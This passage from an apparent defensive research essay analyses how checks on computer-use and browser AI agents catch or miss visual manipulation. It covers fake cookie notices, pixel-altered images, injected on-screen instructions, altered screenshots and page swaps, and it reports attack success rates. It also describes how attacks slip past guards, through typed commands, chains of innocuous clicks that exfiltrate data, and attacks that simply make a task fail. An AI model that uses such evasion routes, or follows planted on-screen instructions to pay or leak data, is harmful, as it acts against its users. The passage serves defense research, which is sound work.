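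Planning in advance doesn't solve this. A designer could reliably mark the sensitive actions in CaMeL-NOVA's program, but a false reading of the screen can still make the "accept cookies" click land on a payment button, and the plan would label that click harmless.

The decision to run a check must therefore depend on something other than the first reader's answer. A program can query the browser for the element at the click coordinates and require a check if that element submits a form or has a label such as "Pay". This works for ordinary web pages, but not for buttons drawn on a canvas or for most desktop programs. The small classifier can inspect every click cheaply, but it misses dangerous buttons that look ordinary.

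A checker can also inspect the request the browser is about to send, instead of the click. A payment request may contain the actual amount and recipient, even if the screen showed something else. Foerster and colleagues mention CeLLMate, a system that applies security rules to an agent's web requests. They say this approach suits browser agents but is hard to extend to desktop software, which has no comparable layer. Even in a browser, each site formats its requests differently, so someone has to write rules for the sites that matter.

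When these methods can't identify an action, it is safer to check it. The agent can skip the check for actions known to be harmless, such as scrolling, instead of listing every dangerous one.

Selective checking also misses attacks that begin with a trivial click, such as closing a fake cookie notice. Also checking every move to a new website, as Chrome does, would cover this case but would cause more false alarms.

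### What the checks cover

A check on clicks doesn't cover text that the agent types. *Visual Confused Deputy* acknowledges that its guard can't detect harm in the body of an email or in a typed command. An agent could click correctly in a terminal window, type a command that deletes a folder, and press Enter. A program can check some typed text against known values, such as an account number against a list of approved payees. Commands are harder to check this way because many different commands can do the same damage.

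The guard also checks each click separately, so it misses harmful sequences of harmless steps. An agent might open a customer list, copy it, start an email, paste the list and press "Send". Each click is ordinary, and a checker would confirm that the agent had read every button correctly. To catch the leak, a system has to track where the pasted data came from. A plan written in advance makes this easier. Foerster and colleagues note that an attacker can steal data from CaMeL-NOVA only if the plan already includes both a step that reads the data and a later step that sends something. A program could look for that combination before the agent starts.

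A check also can't protect against an attacker who just wants the task to fail. When Xu's attack opened a dialog box in the middle of the screen, the agent usually reported that it couldn't continue. A check that halts the run would also leave the task unfinished. Foerster and colleagues rank making a task fail among the easiest goals for an attacker, because one false reading can be enough. They suggest that a company might use such an attack against agents visiting a competitor.

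The table below pairs each of the three types of checker with each of the five kinds of manipulation. "Tested" means an experiment measured that combination, whether or not the checker did well. "Argued" means the result follows from how the checker works, but no experiment has measured it. "Unknown" means there is neither a test nor a clear argument.

| Manipulation | Second vision or language model | Small classifier at the click target | Deterministic check |
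|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes in an uploaded image | **Tested.** One altered banner got past GPT-5's review. A blind re-reading might do better, but that is only argued. | **Argued.** It helps little, because the attacker's product looks as harmless as the others. | **Tested.** Qian and Kang's price check cut attack success from 82% to 12%. |
| Fake interface elements | **Tested.** Two reviewers flagged 5 of 10 fake cookie notices. DUDE's evaluator cut deceptive clicks from 23.5% to 1.5%. | **Argued.** A fake button styled like a permitted one would pass. | **Argued.** A link's destination can expose a fake that leads to another site. |
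| Visible text that gives instructions | **Tested.** Supervisor cut attack success from 67.5% to about 15%. | **Tested, in simulation only.** The text channel flagged all 50 explanations that researchers had replaced with dangerous ones. | **Argued.** Comparing readings doesn't help, but a spending limit still applies. |
| Altered screenshot | **Argued.** A different model may resist pixel changes computed for the first, but swapped buttons require a separate screenshot. | **Tested.** The image channel recognised the restricted button when it received an accurate screenshot. | **Argued.** Comparing the image with a separate screenshot or the DOM would expose the change. |
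| Page changed after the reading | **Argued.** A new screenshot helps, but the model's response time creates another gap. | **Unknown.** *Visual Confused Deputy* describes the problem but doesn't test the guard against it. | **Tested.** Xu's comparison stopped all 180 visible changes but only 1 of 45 invisible ones. |
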